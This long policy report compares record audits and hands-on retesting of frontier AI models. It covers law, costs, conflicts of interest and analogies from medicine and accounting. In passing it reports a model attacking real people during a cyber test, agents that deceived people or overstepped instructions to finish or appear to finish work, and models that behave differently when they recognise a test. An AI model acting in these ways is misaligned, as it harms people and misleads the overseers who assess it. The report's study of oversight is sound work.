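If AISI can lose access, more depends on its American counterpart, CAISSI. CAISSI is independent of the developers, but critics doubt that it is independent of the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials there. They would report to two White House officials, including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, whose office had made the request to hold models back from AISI.

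*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a follow-up Associated Press story that ABC News ran in November, cites two anonymous former government officials who said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring CAISSI more influence and perhaps more money.

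There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a finding, but the lack of publication is still a serious problem. A hands-on reassessment is useful to the public only if somebody reports the result. Because CAISSI hasn't reported any results, outsiders can't tell whether it agreed with a developer, disagreed or never looked. An unpublished reassessment may still lead officials to press a developer for changes, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

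### Models that stay inside the company

Most hands-on testing takes place shortly before a release. Similarly, the executive order's 30-day window comes before a developer shares a model with trusted partners, so a developer that never shares the model never reaches that window. The developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, but it doesn't have to.

This is a particular problem for judgments about automating AI research, because a model can speed up or sabotage a company's research while only the company's staff are using it. When METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, it relied partly on evidence from public use, which doesn't exist for an internal model.

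Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including how it uses AI internally. They would combine periodic reviews with extra ones after a serious incident or a major change. In its pilot, METR similarly assessed each company's strongest internal models at a set time rather than waiting for a launch.

A record audit is easier than outside testing to extend to internal models, provided the company writes down its reasoning. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers the unreleased Model 2 and includes a section on how Anthropic reviews models before staff start to use them. METR could examine that reasoning without access to the model. Testing requires much more trust, because an internal model may be the company's most valuable secret. Even METR's team at Anthropic in October did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models.

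### What the law requires

Few laws give an outsider the right to do either check.

| Rule | Outside look at the records? | Outside testing of the model? | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, by the EU's AI Office | Yes, with two exceptions | Yes, by not signing the Code |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the AI Office asks | Yes, if the AI Office decides to | Not without risking a fine |
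| US Executive Order 14409 | No | Yes, of hacking abilities | Yes, on paper |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Does not apply |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Does not apply |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, in annual audits from 2028 | Not necessarily | No |

The EU comes closest to requiring both. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, in practice the most capable models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test such a model, as well as testing it themselves. The evaluators should get adequate access, computing power and time, and the Code suggests 20 business days for most tests, twice what METR had with Mythos 5.1.

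A signatory can skip outside testing if its new model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory looked for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any. The first exception could be a large loophole, because deciding that one model is as safe as another can take expert judgment. Under the second, a shortage of evaluators could leave a model without an outside test even if its developer wanted one.

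Signatories must also send the AI Office, which enforces these rules, a report explaining why they consider the model's risks acceptable, including any reports from outside evaluators. This gives the office the material for a record audit, though the Code does not require it to do one in any depth.

The office has stronger powers under the Act itself, which it has been able to enforce since August 2026. It can demand documents from a developer. If those don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike METR and AISI, the EU therefore has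 the legal power to order both checks on the same judgment.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires neither check. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so.

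SB 53 does make a later record audit easier. If a company redacts a document it has to publish, it must keep the full version for five years. Companies may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risks from using their models internally, so the law at least covers models that nobody outside the company can test. But an auditor would need much more than a summary of the company's own assessments.

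New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Outsiders will have more records to read, but the act doesn't entitle them to see the private evidence or test the model.

Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An audit requires access to the company's records, and from 2028, when the requirement starts, these developers will no longer be able to refuse to be audited. Annual audits are less suited to fresh testing, because a developer may release several models between audits, and the auditor would often be examining a decision made months earlier.

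## What does each check cost, and who is able to do it?

A record audit mostly takes time from experienced readers and the developer's own staff. A hands-on reassessment also needs tests, computing power and a secure place to run them, and assessors have to pay for much of this again with each new model.

### What a record audit costs

METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports took weeks or months, although METR presumably spent some of that time waiting for answers, which the developer's staff have to supply. For Opus 4.6, METR asked for clarification or more information on over two dozen points, and one item on its 2025 checklist led Anthropic to go back and investigate its own training. Lawyers and security staff may also have to decide what the auditor can see and publish.

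A developer can save money by asking for a quick review, but it loses some of the benefit. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) advises that reviews of a whole safety argument work best with plenty of time and repeated exchanges between reviewers and developer. It also warns that such a review describes one moment and may miss later changes, so somebody has to repeat it. The second review should cost less if the same people do it, because they already know the argument and can focus on what has changed.

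### Building a test and running it

Running a test can be cheap. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated company network, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost about $168. Twelve runs at that price would cost roughly $2,000.

AISI took five months to build the network and has not said what it cost. If four engineers worked on it full-time at $150,000 a year each, their labor alone would cost $250,000, enough to pay for nearly 1,500 runs.

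Assessors can spread the cost of building a test over every model they use it on, as long as the test stays hard enough. Zero Energy no longer challenges the two Astra models. It can still show whether a weaker or cheaper model has caught up, but AISI will need a harder test to find the limits of stronger models.

Low running costs can also be misleading. In July 2026, AISI warned that developers and policymakers could underestimate models by testing them on small computing budgets, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A run on Zero Energy ends when the model succeeds, but a model that keeps failing can use up its whole budget, and the assessor then has to decide whether to pay for more.

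Comparing models with people becomes more expensive as models improve, because the tasks needed to test them take longer. An assessor has to either estimate how long a task takes an expert or pay experts to attempt it. Ten attempts at a 20-hour task would take 200 hours of expert time, while ten attempts at a three-week task would take 30 weeks, and a test usually contains many tasks.

A broad assessment needs several kinds of test. METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges to judge what AI agents could do inside the four companies in its pilot. In one challenge, agents tried to hack METR's infrastructure, and in another they had to work out how to mimic sunlight. METR also drew on company information and public evidence. For a different part of the pilot, a METR researcher spent weeks working inside Anthropic.

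Dangerous tests also need secure facilities. After Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several AISI teams, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how they design the tests and their environments. By October 1 AISI was able to resume most of its evaluations. The monitoring will add to the cost of future tests.

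Assessors can avoid duplicating some work by sharing tools. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software. At least one government unit uses Hawk, a platform METR released for running tests on a large scale. Outside firms can also build tests, such as DualChem, which the data company Scale AI designed to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). If assessors also share the tests themselves, the tests may end up in a developer's training data, which makes high scores less meaningful.

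### Budgets, staff and the pace of releases

The three main outside assessors differ greatly in size.

| Assessor | Yearly budget | Staff | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66 million, before an increase announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff, plus others | UK government |
| CAISSI | $10 million | About 30 | US government |
| METR | No total stated | 25 technical and 7 operations staff, plus leaders and policy staff | Donations |

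The AI Security Institute (AISI) supplied its own figures. It also has priority access to public computing resources worth more than £1.5 billion. In October the British government promised it another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). The yearly increase depends on the period the money covers.

CAISSI's budget is about one-eighth of AISI's, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. Gold's CNN report, *‘It feels like early COVID’*, estimates the center's staff at roughly 30 and its funding at under $15 million. Its director was out within days of being hired in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Some officials would rather have the National Security Agency run the tests. Others told CNN that CAISSI is the only agency with the right staff, and that the NSA's secrecy rules would complicate the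 work.

These organizations have many models to assess. Between February and November 2026, Anthropic released at least seven models or versions, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released at least nine, from GPT-5.5 to the two GPT-6.2 models. Five of these 16 came out in September, starting with GPT-6 Astra, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) dates to the beginning of the month.

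That is a rate of about 19 releases a year from two companies, not counting Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. Dividing its whole budget equally among 19 releases would give CAISI a little over $500,000 for each and AISI about £3.5 million. Neither could spend that much, because both also do research, build tools and advise officials. A single release can also require separate judgments about hacking, biological weapons, AI research and misalignment.

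Assessing a company at regular intervals takes less effort than assessing every model it releases. METR thinks this is much more promising for risks from misalignment, because one assessment can cover several models, including those used only inside the company. But a periodic assessment may come too late to affect a particular release.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn AISI not to overstretch its technical staff, whom they call its most critical asset. This is advice about how the institute should grow, and they offer no evidence that its staff are already overworked. The strain on AISI's capacity is better documented for the security work, which took up several teams while the riskiest tests were on hold.

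### Which experts each check needs

Auditing an argument about biological risk still requires a biologist. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a test built around the steps that experts consider the bottleneck in developing a biological weapon. An auditor from any field could confirm that the developer ran the test and reported the scores correctly, but only someone who knows the laboratory work could judge whether those steps are the bottleneck and whether the questions about them are difficult enough.

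METR reached this limit when it reviewed the Opus 4.6 judgment. It lacked the expertise to examine Anthropic's comparison of AI research with fields such as weapons development, and more documents from Anthropic would not have solved that problem.

The checks also require different skills from the experts. According to the Forum, people who review a safety argument need experience with how such arguments work and enough independence to challenge the developer's assumptions. People who test a model by their own methods need to be able to draw out its abilities and imagine how somebody might misuse it. The Forum says that experts who are highly skilled at drawing out a model's abilities and also have deep knowledge of a dangerous field "remain scarce". A team can pair a biologist with an engineer, but the two need time to learn enough of each other's work to notice a badly designed test.

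Some questions also require people with government clearance. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told CNN that it is hard for anyone outside government to measure whether a model knows classified information and might leak it. A nonprofit with excellent testers could still be unable to grade the model's answers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri estimate that Britain's wider industry of firms and think tanks that check AI systems has 12,500 jobs. Probably only a small share of these workers could assess an argument about biological weapons or automated AI research. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that assess AI used in critical infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify firms that meet them. AISI would need a broader mandate from the government to do this. Certification would make qualified assessors easier to find, but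 training new ones would take longer.

### Conflicts of interest in a small field

Developers and assessors recruit from the same group of people. Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she joined AISI, where she became chief technology officer and, in September 2026, vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Paul Christiano was a senior figure at OpenAI and later the senior technical adviser at CAISSI.

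This movement helps because people who have trained models know which questions to ask and which answers to distrust. But an assessor may be reviewing the work of friends, still own shares in a former employer, or hope to work for the developer later. AISI pays less than private companies, so its staff could often earn more by moving to a company they have tested. Rules on shareholdings and a waiting period between jobs would reduce these risks, but strict rules would also exclude some of the few people who can do the work.

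The Forum describes helping to design a developer's own tests as a common use of outside expertise. Specialists hired for this can't then give an independent opinion on whether those tests are any good. If only a handful of biologists are suitable, a developer could disqualify most of the potential reviewers just by asking them for help.

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. But it does use "significant free tokens" from developers for its tests and research. This gives developers some influence over METR, which would otherwise have to pay for much more computing or test less. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments. Some of its donors, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, support work on catastrophic risks from AI, so not all the financial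 pressure on METR favors developers.

METR also receives money from AISI and has a small contract with the European AI Office. The assessors are therefore less independent of one another than a list of their names suggests, since some share funding as well as tools. These ties are not evidence that METR adjusts its findings to suit either body.

Government bodies are free of some commercial pressures, but they have interests of their own. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. More funding would probably make CAISI a better check on OpenAI, but CAISI would be in an awkward position if it owed its budget partly to lobbying by a company it tests. In Britain, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory will detect and track biological threats, which is separate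 from AISI's testing, but the government that runs AISI will have more to lose from a dispute with either company.

### Dividing a fixed amount of expert time

A shortage of experts limits how many judgments an assessor can check. As an invented example, suppose that each year an assessor has 120 expert-weeks and developers make 20 major judgments. A record audit takes 6 expert-weeks. A hands-on reassessment takes 30, with 20 spent building a test and 10 spent running it and interpreting the results.

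| Plan | Expert-weeks | Judgments checked | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit everything | 20 × 6 = 120 | 20 of 20 | Evidence and reasoning examined, but no new measurements |
| Retest, building a new test each time | 4 × 30 = 120 | 4 of 20 | New measurements on 4, nothing on the other 16 |
| Retest, using each of two tests four times | (2 × 20) + (8 × 10) = 120 | 8 of 20 | New measurements on 8, nothing on the other 12 |
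| Divide the time equally | (10 × 6) + (2 × 30) = 120 | 12 of 20 | 10 audited, 2 retested, nothing on the other 8 |

Suppose that 4 of the 20 judgments are wrong, and that an audit exposes a wrong judgment 30% of the time and a retest 80% of the time. Auditing all 20 would expose 1.2 of the wrong judgments on average. Retesting four judgments chosen at random, with a new test for each, would expose only 0.64, because most of the wrong ones would not be retested. If the assessor could use each test four times, the average would rise to 1.28, slightly more than auditing everything.

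The assessor's choice of which judgments to retest also makes a large difference. If it retested only four but included two of the wrong ones, it would expose 1.6 wrong judgments on average.

Real assessors don't know any of these rates. The example also assumes that one expert's week can replace any other's, but a hacking specialist can't audit a claim about pathogens. The third plan works only if the same test suits four judgments and stays difficult enough for all of them.

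### Can AI agents do some of the work?

AI agents could relieve part of the shortage. In METR's pilot, agents did best where progress was easy to verify, as it is in much of the work of building and running tests and in some auditing. For example, an agent could list every figure that differs between a risk report and a system card, and a person could then check each discrepancy in minutes. A comparison of this kind revealed the five changed answers behind Anthropic's "0 of 16".

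Developers already use models to help judge other models. For example, Anthropic used an automated judge to read its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. Human experts could not read so many transcripts closely for every release, but somebody still has to measure how often the automated judge is right.

Agents are less suited to the tacit part of the work, because METR found them weaker at strategic judgment and at understanding what an adversary might do. An assessor needs these skills to judge which claim in a report matters most, or how a developer might have fooled itself. METR also found that on hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the work or appear to have finished it, so an agent that claims to have checked 200 documents may not have done so.

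Unnoticed poor work would be particularly damaging in a safety assessment. If an agent makes little effort to draw out a dangerous ability, the result looks the same as if the model under test lacked that ability. An agent that skims a developer's records may report no problems, and the developer will appear to have passed.

As a precaution, assessors can plant known errors in some of the records and count how many the agent finds, or give it the same task under different descriptions and compare the results. They can also give the same work to models from several companies, which would avoid relying on a developer's own model to assess that developer. None of these methods is foolproof, because an agent may recognize a planted error as a test and work harder on it, and models from different companies may share a weakness.

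In the invented example, if agents halved the time needed for an audit, the assessor could audit all 20 judgments in 60 expert-weeks and use the other 60 for two full retests. There would be no saving if experts needed an extra three weeks per audit to check the agents' work.

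## Does a second expert judge better with or without the first one's reasons?

Outside experts can test a model before or after they read the developer's reasons. No published trial appears to have compared the two orders for AI models, or compared record audits with hands-on reassessments. But researchers have studied how well pathologists, psychiatrists and financial auditors check the judgments of colleagues or clients. The best evidence comes from pathology, where knowing the first opinion made experts agree more often but had little effect on their accuracy.

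### How a first diagnosis sways pathologists

Pathologists diagnose melanoma, a skin cancer, by examining thin slices of skin under a microscope. These diagnoses are much like tacit judgments about an AI model, because experts often disagree about the harder cases and no single measurement settles them. Joann Elmore of UCLA and her colleagues ran a randomized trial, *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions* (2022), to test whether one expert's diagnosis influences the next expert's.

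The trial involved 149 dermatopathologists, who specialize in skin samples. Each read 18 biopsies without seeing anyone else's diagnosis, then read the same 18 again at least a year later. UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?* says nobody told them that they had seen the samples before. This time, for a random selection of cases, the researchers showed them another dermatopathologist's real diagnosis, which was always more or less severe than the participant's first reading. For the other cases, the researchers told them that no earlier diagnosis was available.

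Some participants would have changed their minds anyway, so the researchers compared how often they did so with and without seeing the other diagnosis. Seeing a more severe diagnosis made participants 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe one. Seeing a milder diagnosis made them 1.38 times as likely to move to a milder one. For example, if 20% of readings would have become more severe anyway, about 30% would do so after participants saw a more severe diagnosis.

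Some of these changes were from right to wrong. MDedge's *Second opinions on melanocytic lesions swayed when first opinion is known* reports that participants whose first reading had been correct were 1.96 times as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis if they were shown one, compared with 1.46 times for participants whose first reading had been wrong. The margins of error overlap, so it isn't clear that participants with the right answer were easier to sway.

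Healio (2022) reports that 85% of participants preferred to receive the earlier diagnosis before offering a second opinion. Participants were also poor judges of their own independence. Before the trial, 31% said they did not take earlier reports into consideration, but MDedge reports that the earlier diagnosis swayed this group too, and that the difference from the others was not statistically significant. An AI assessor's assurance that the developer's view had no influence is therefore weak evidence.

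Elmore recommends blind second opinions when the goal is an independent diagnosis, but her trial doesn't show that they are more accurate overall. The researchers always showed participants a diagnosis that differed from their own, so anyone who had been right saw a wrong one, and moving towards it could only make their diagnosis worse. In ordinary practice the first diagnosis is often right, and seeing it may keep the second reader from making a mistake.

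Several of the same researchers compared accuracy directly in *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions* (Kerr, Longton and colleagues, 2022). They used 100 biopsies, sorted into five classes from harmless moles to the more advanced invasive melanomas. They compared diagnoses by one reader, by three readers working independently, and by three readers working in turn, each of whom saw the earlier diagnoses. For groups of three, they used the majority diagnosis, or the middle one if all three differed.

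| | One reader | Three blind readers | Three readers who saw earlier diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three readers agreed | Does not apply | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three agreed, when the joint diagnosis was wrong | Does not apply | 19.0% | 29.9% |

The extra readers improved accuracy modestly, by almost the same amount whether or not they were blind. But disagreement was a better sign of error when they were blind. If a hospital re-examined every biopsy on which the three readers differed, it would catch 81% of the wrong diagnoses from blind groups and 70% of those from the other groups. On these figures, about 12% of the unanimous diagnoses from blind groups were also wrong, compared with about 15% from the other groups.

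The third reader in a sequence was also more confident, by about half a point on a six-point scale, when they agreed with the first two. One biopsy in the study came from a melanoma in the most serious class. Seven of the 16 groups who saw earlier diagnoses placed it at least two classes too low, and two of those seven were unanimous.

The blind readings came from 74 dermatopathologists in an earlier study and the non-blind second and third opinions from 151 in a later one, so readers were not randomly assigned to the two conditions, although the groups had similar backgrounds. The non-blind readers also saw only the earlier diagnosis, not the reasons for it. An AI developer's risk report gives reasons, which might help an assessor find a mistake or might make a wrong conclusion more persuasive. We can't determine from either pathology study which is more likely.

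### Why shared material raises agreement

Psychiatrists have a similar problem when they measure how reliable their diagnoses are. The easier method is to have a second clinician make a diagnosis from a recording of the first clinician's interview with the patient. The other is to have the second clinician hold a new interview. A record audit is like the first method, because the auditor works from material the developer collected, while a hands-on reassessment is like the second.

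In a 2015 study, Chmielewski and colleagues found much lower agreement when the second clinician held a new interview than when they used a recording of the first one. *The Need for a More Rigorous Approach to Diagnostic Reliability* (2020) argues that most published agreement figures for personality disorders are inflated because they come from recordings, and that agreement between separate interviews is far lower.

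*Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women*, a newer study, also used both methods. Diagnoses made from the recording differed from those made in the first interview in only 2.2% of decisions under DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. For separate interviews, the study reports agreement as kappa, which is 0 if clinicians agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. Every diagnosis had a kappa of at least 0.66. This is respectable, but if each clinician gave the diagnosis to half of the patients, a kappa of 0.66 would mean that they disagreed about 17% of them.

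Part of the explanation is that two people who rely on the same recording lack the same information. Helena Kraemer, a consultant to the task force that wrote DSM-5, explained in Psychiatric News' *DSM Developers Employ Strategies to Strengthen Diagnostic Reliability* that the same patient may present differently on different days. A second clinician who reviews the same material doesn't see that variation. Suppose a patient with bipolar disorder doesn't mention a past manic episode. The interviewer and the person listening to the recording may both diagnose depression, and comparing their diagnoses wouldn't reveal the mistake. In a new interview, the second clinician might ask a different question and learn about the episode.

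A recording can also reveal what the first clinician thought. In *Psychometric evaluation of the Clinical Interview for Externalizing Disorders (ILF-EXTERNAL)*, researchers studied interviews with parents about their children's behavior. They hid the first clinician's ratings from the second but admit that the second could have guessed them from questions such as "So the forgetfulness is very pronounced?" Similarly, an auditor who never sees an AI developer's conclusion may be able to infer it from the tests the developer chose to run.

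Using the same interview can make two clinicians agree more often without making either more accurate, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a diagnosis is either yes or no, that 20% of interviews point to the wrong answer, and that each clinician misreads the evidence 10% of the time. Whether or not they share an interview, each clinician is right 74% of the time, mostly by reading a good interview correctly and occasionally by misreading a misleading one. They agree 82% of the time if they use the same interview. If they hold separate interviews, and a misleading interview for one doesn't make a misleading interview for the other more likely, they agree only about 62% of the time.

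The "0 of 16" figure in Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 was misleading in this way. Ten reviewers who had read only that report would all have got the same exaggerated impression of how much the staff agreed, so the tenth reviewer's opinion would have added very little to the first's.

The DSM-5 field trials used only separate interviews for this reason. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I* (2013), 279 clinicians took part and 2,246 patients enrolled, over 86% of whom had two interviews. The organizers scheduled the second interview four hours to two weeks after the first, long enough to treat the diagnoses as independent but short enough that few patients would fall ill or recover in between.

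Separate interviews don't guarantee the right answer either, because a patient determined to hide a symptom may hide it from both clinicians. The lower agreement can also be an unpleasant surprise. *Repeat psychiatric interviews often shift diagnoses within days* (epocrates, 2026), which summarizes a recent meta-analysis, puts overall agreement between repeated interviews at a moderate 0.69. People who commission an independent assessment of an AI model should likewise expect more disagreement than they would get from a review of the developer's documents, even if everyone involved is competent.

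### Three ways to audit an estimate

Financial auditors follow written rules for checking judgments. Company accounts contain many estimates, such as how much of a bank's lending will never be repaid. These estimates usually depend on subjective assumptions, and nobody knows the right answer when the accounts are due. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) standard *AS 2501* allows auditors to check estimates using three approaches, alone or in combination. *ISA 540 Flowchart Three Testing Approaches*, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), shows that the international standard has much the same three.

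| Approach | What the auditor does | Closest equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Test the company's process | Examines the methods, data and main assumptions behind the estimate | Record audit |
| Develop an independent estimate | Produces a figure or range, at least partly from the auditor's own methods, data or assumptions, and compares it with the company's | Hands-on reassessment |
| Use later events | Compares the estimate with what happened afterwards | Following the model after release |

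The American standard gives detailed instructions for the first approach. Auditors have to identify the most important assumptions, such as those the company could easily bias or those where a small change would alter the estimate considerably. They also have to check whether these assumptions are consistent with ones the company uses elsewhere. METR did something similar when it asked Anthropic to identify its critical evidence.

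Auditors must also look for bias across all of a company's estimates together, since each estimate can be defensible on its own even if they all lean the same way. Reviewers of AI developers could do the same. In 2026 Anthropic judged several successive models to be below its threshold for automating AI research, sometimes with little confidence. Each judgment may have been right, but a reviewer could compare them to see whether the company had resolved its doubts in the same direction every time.

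When auditors make an independent estimate, the PCAOB tells them to take account of the company's process and main assumptions, so that they don't overlook a relevant factor. If they use the company's data, they have to test it first. This is a reasonable way to avoid mistakes made from ignorance, but it means the estimate isn't blind, and the company's figure could influence theirs.

Later events count only to the extent that they reflect conditions on the date of the estimate. The PCAOB adds that conditions are more likely to have changed as more time passes. The same applies to judgments about a model. If somebody replaced a junior researcher with Opus 4.6 a year after its release, much better scaffolding might be the reason, and Anthropic's February judgment about the following three months could still have been correct.

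In practice, auditors seem to lean towards checking the company's own work. Griffith, Hammersley and Kadous (2015), in *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers*, interviewed 24 very experienced auditors to find out why problems with audits of complex estimates persisted after years of investment in improving them. They describe these audits as verification of management's numbers and argue that institutional pressures shape the practice. An auditor who starts with the company's figure may confirm each part of it without asking what figure the evidence as a whole supports. Interviews can't show how often this leads to a wrong result.

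In a related experiment, *Auditor Mindsets and Audits of Complex Estimates*, Griffith, Hammersley and colleagues (2015) tried to change how auditors thought about the evidence. The intervention made them better at noticing contradictory information from different parts of the audit and at identifying unreasonable estimates. Further analysis suggests that they improved by thinking differently rather than by working harder. This is encouraging for record audits of AI models, which also depend on noticing contradictions between documents.

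### Testing first and reading the record second

Kerr and colleagues suggest that pathologists begin with a blind reading and then discuss the case if they disagree. AI assessors could do much the same. Before seeing the developer's conclusion or reasons, they would write down what they concluded, why, and how confident they were. Then they would read the developer's record. They could still change their minds, but readers of the final report could see both opinions and what had caused the change. METR didn't follow this order with Opus 4.6, as it had already read Anthropic's case.

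Withholding the entire record from assessors would do too much harm, because it also contains facts they need. *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis* describes a panel that diagnosed 99 moles and melanomas, first from the slides alone and later with clinical information. The panel agreed completely on 36 cases at first and on 51 once it had the information. The number of cases with a majority consensus rose much less, from 89 to 91.

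Here too, more agreement doesn't prove more accuracy. But facts about the patient give a pathologist additional evidence about the disease, whereas a colleague's diagnosis is mostly an interpretation of the slide the pathologist is about to examine. Even the blind readers in Kerr's study knew the patient's age and sex and where on the body the sample came from.

Before testing a model, assessors should therefore get the facts that affect how they test and interpret it, such as the exact version, the tools that bring out its best performance, and whether training penalized it for writing about deception. They can read the developer's rating, its argument and its staff's opinions after testing. Some material is harder to classify, such as a list of the model's typical mistakes. The list is factual, but the developer may have chosen mistakes that support its view, so assessors would do better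 to read it after testing too.

Someone has to separate the two kinds of information. In the DSM-5 field trials, clinicians who had screened a patient could not conduct that patient's diagnostic interviews, because they already knew too much. Similarly, an AI assessor could appoint one person to deal with the developer and pass on the necessary facts, while the testers remained blind. This is harder for a small team, and testers may still learn the developer's view from public sources. AISI's testers, for example, almost certainly saw OpenAI's public warning about GPT-6 Astra.

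An assessor with only ten business days also has good reason to read the record first, since they can then find the weakest claim in the developer's argument and test it. Testers who start without it may spend those days rediscovering what the developer already knows. As a compromise, the assessor could spend the first few days on the main question before reading the record, write down a provisional answer, and use the remaining time to test specific claims in the record. The provisional answer would be rougher than a full assessment, but the developer's view would not have shaped it.

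### Where the comparison fails

Elmore's trial randomly assigned participants to see either a more severe or a less severe diagnosis, so the influence ran in both directions. An AI developer that wants to release a model is more likely to err towards "safe enough". If its opinion sways outside assessors as a colleague's diagnosis sways pathologists, most of their resulting errors will probably be in the same direction. But assessors know about this conflict of interest and may discount the developer's opinion more than a pathologist would discount a colleague's.

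A biopsy slide is also much the same for every reader, while a developer and an outside assessor may disagree because they tested different versions of a model. Psychiatrists have a similar problem. *The interrater reliability of the Swedish version of the Structured Clinical Interview* warns that a patient's condition may change between interviews, and that a patient who remembers the first may try to repeat the same answers in the second or deliberately give different ones. AI assessors have one advantage, because a developer can keep an exact copy of the model and start every test without any memory of earlier ones.

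Unlike a skin sample, though, a model may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. This evaluation awareness could mislead the developer and an outside assessor in the same way, even if they ran separate tests. Blinding keeps one expert's opinion from influencing the other's, but it wouldn't prevent this error, because both experts would be observing the same unrepresentative behavior.

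The most serious difference is that a judgment about an AI model often can't be checked against a later outcome. A bank eventually finds out which customers repaid their loans. Pathologists could in principle follow patients for years to see whether a cancer spread, although Kerr and colleagues instead scored their readers against the consensus of three specialists. But the absence of an attack proves very little about whether a model could have helped somebody build a weapon. And if a developer decides that a model is dangerous and adds strong safeguards, those may prevent the events that would have shown whether it was right.

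Researchers could still measure how much a developer's opinion sways outside experts, since Elmore's main result did not depend on knowing the correct diagnosis. A body such as AISI could give its specialists the same test transcripts from a model and randomly choose which of them also see the developer's rating. If those specialists agreed with the developer more closely than the others did, the difference would show how much the rating swayed them. A dozen specialists judging one model could detect only a large effect, so several institutes would probably have to pool results from many models.

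## What does it mean when the two checks disagree, or agree?

A record audit can find a developer's reasoning sound or faulty, and outside experts who test the model can confirm or contradict the developer's conclusion, so there are four possible outcomes.

### The four outcomes

| Outcome | What it shows about the developer | What it shows about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, conclusion confirmed | Its process worked, at least this time | The conclusion is probably true, unless both sides made the same mistake |
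| Faulty reasoning, conclusion confirmed | It was lucky, or had good reasons that it didn't write down | The conclusion is probably true, but mainly because of the assessor's evidence |
| Sound reasoning, conclusion contradicted | Its evidence was incomplete or misleading, or the assessor is wrong | Nobody should rely on the conclusion until someone explains the difference |
| Faulty reasoning, conclusion contradicted | Its process may have failed on other models too | The conclusion is in serious doubt |

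METR found Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 4.6 faulty but confirmed its conclusion, so Anthropic's decision about that model could stand. A developer in this position still has to repair its process before it judges the next model, because the same reasoning might have cleared a more dangerous one. Developers might easily overlook this and treat the confirmed conclusion as a vindication.

If the developer's reasoning was sound but outside experts contradict its conclusion, the developer may have done nothing wrong. It may have used the best testing methods known at the time, and the outside experts may have found a better one. In that case, the developer should reopen any earlier judgments that relied on the old method.

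Many real checks don't fit the table. AISI supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating by testing the models, not by auditing OpenAI's reasoning. Other tests, like METR's test of Mythos 5, are inconclusive, and a developer shouldn't count them as confirmation.

### Why outside experts might contradict a developer

When outside experts contradict a developer, the two sides may not actually disagree about the model. The contradiction has at least seven possible explanations, and several can be true at once.

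| Explanation | Example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | The developer has months of internal use, and the assessor has new test tasks | Exchange transcripts and records, then have both sides judge again |
| Elicitation | One side used better prompts or a larger computing budget | Have each side run the model with the other's setup |
| Model version | The assessor tested an early checkpoint | Rerun both sides' tests on one version |
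| Reading of the threshold | The two sides disagree about what it means to "replace" a researcher | Restate the threshold as an event that both can forecast |
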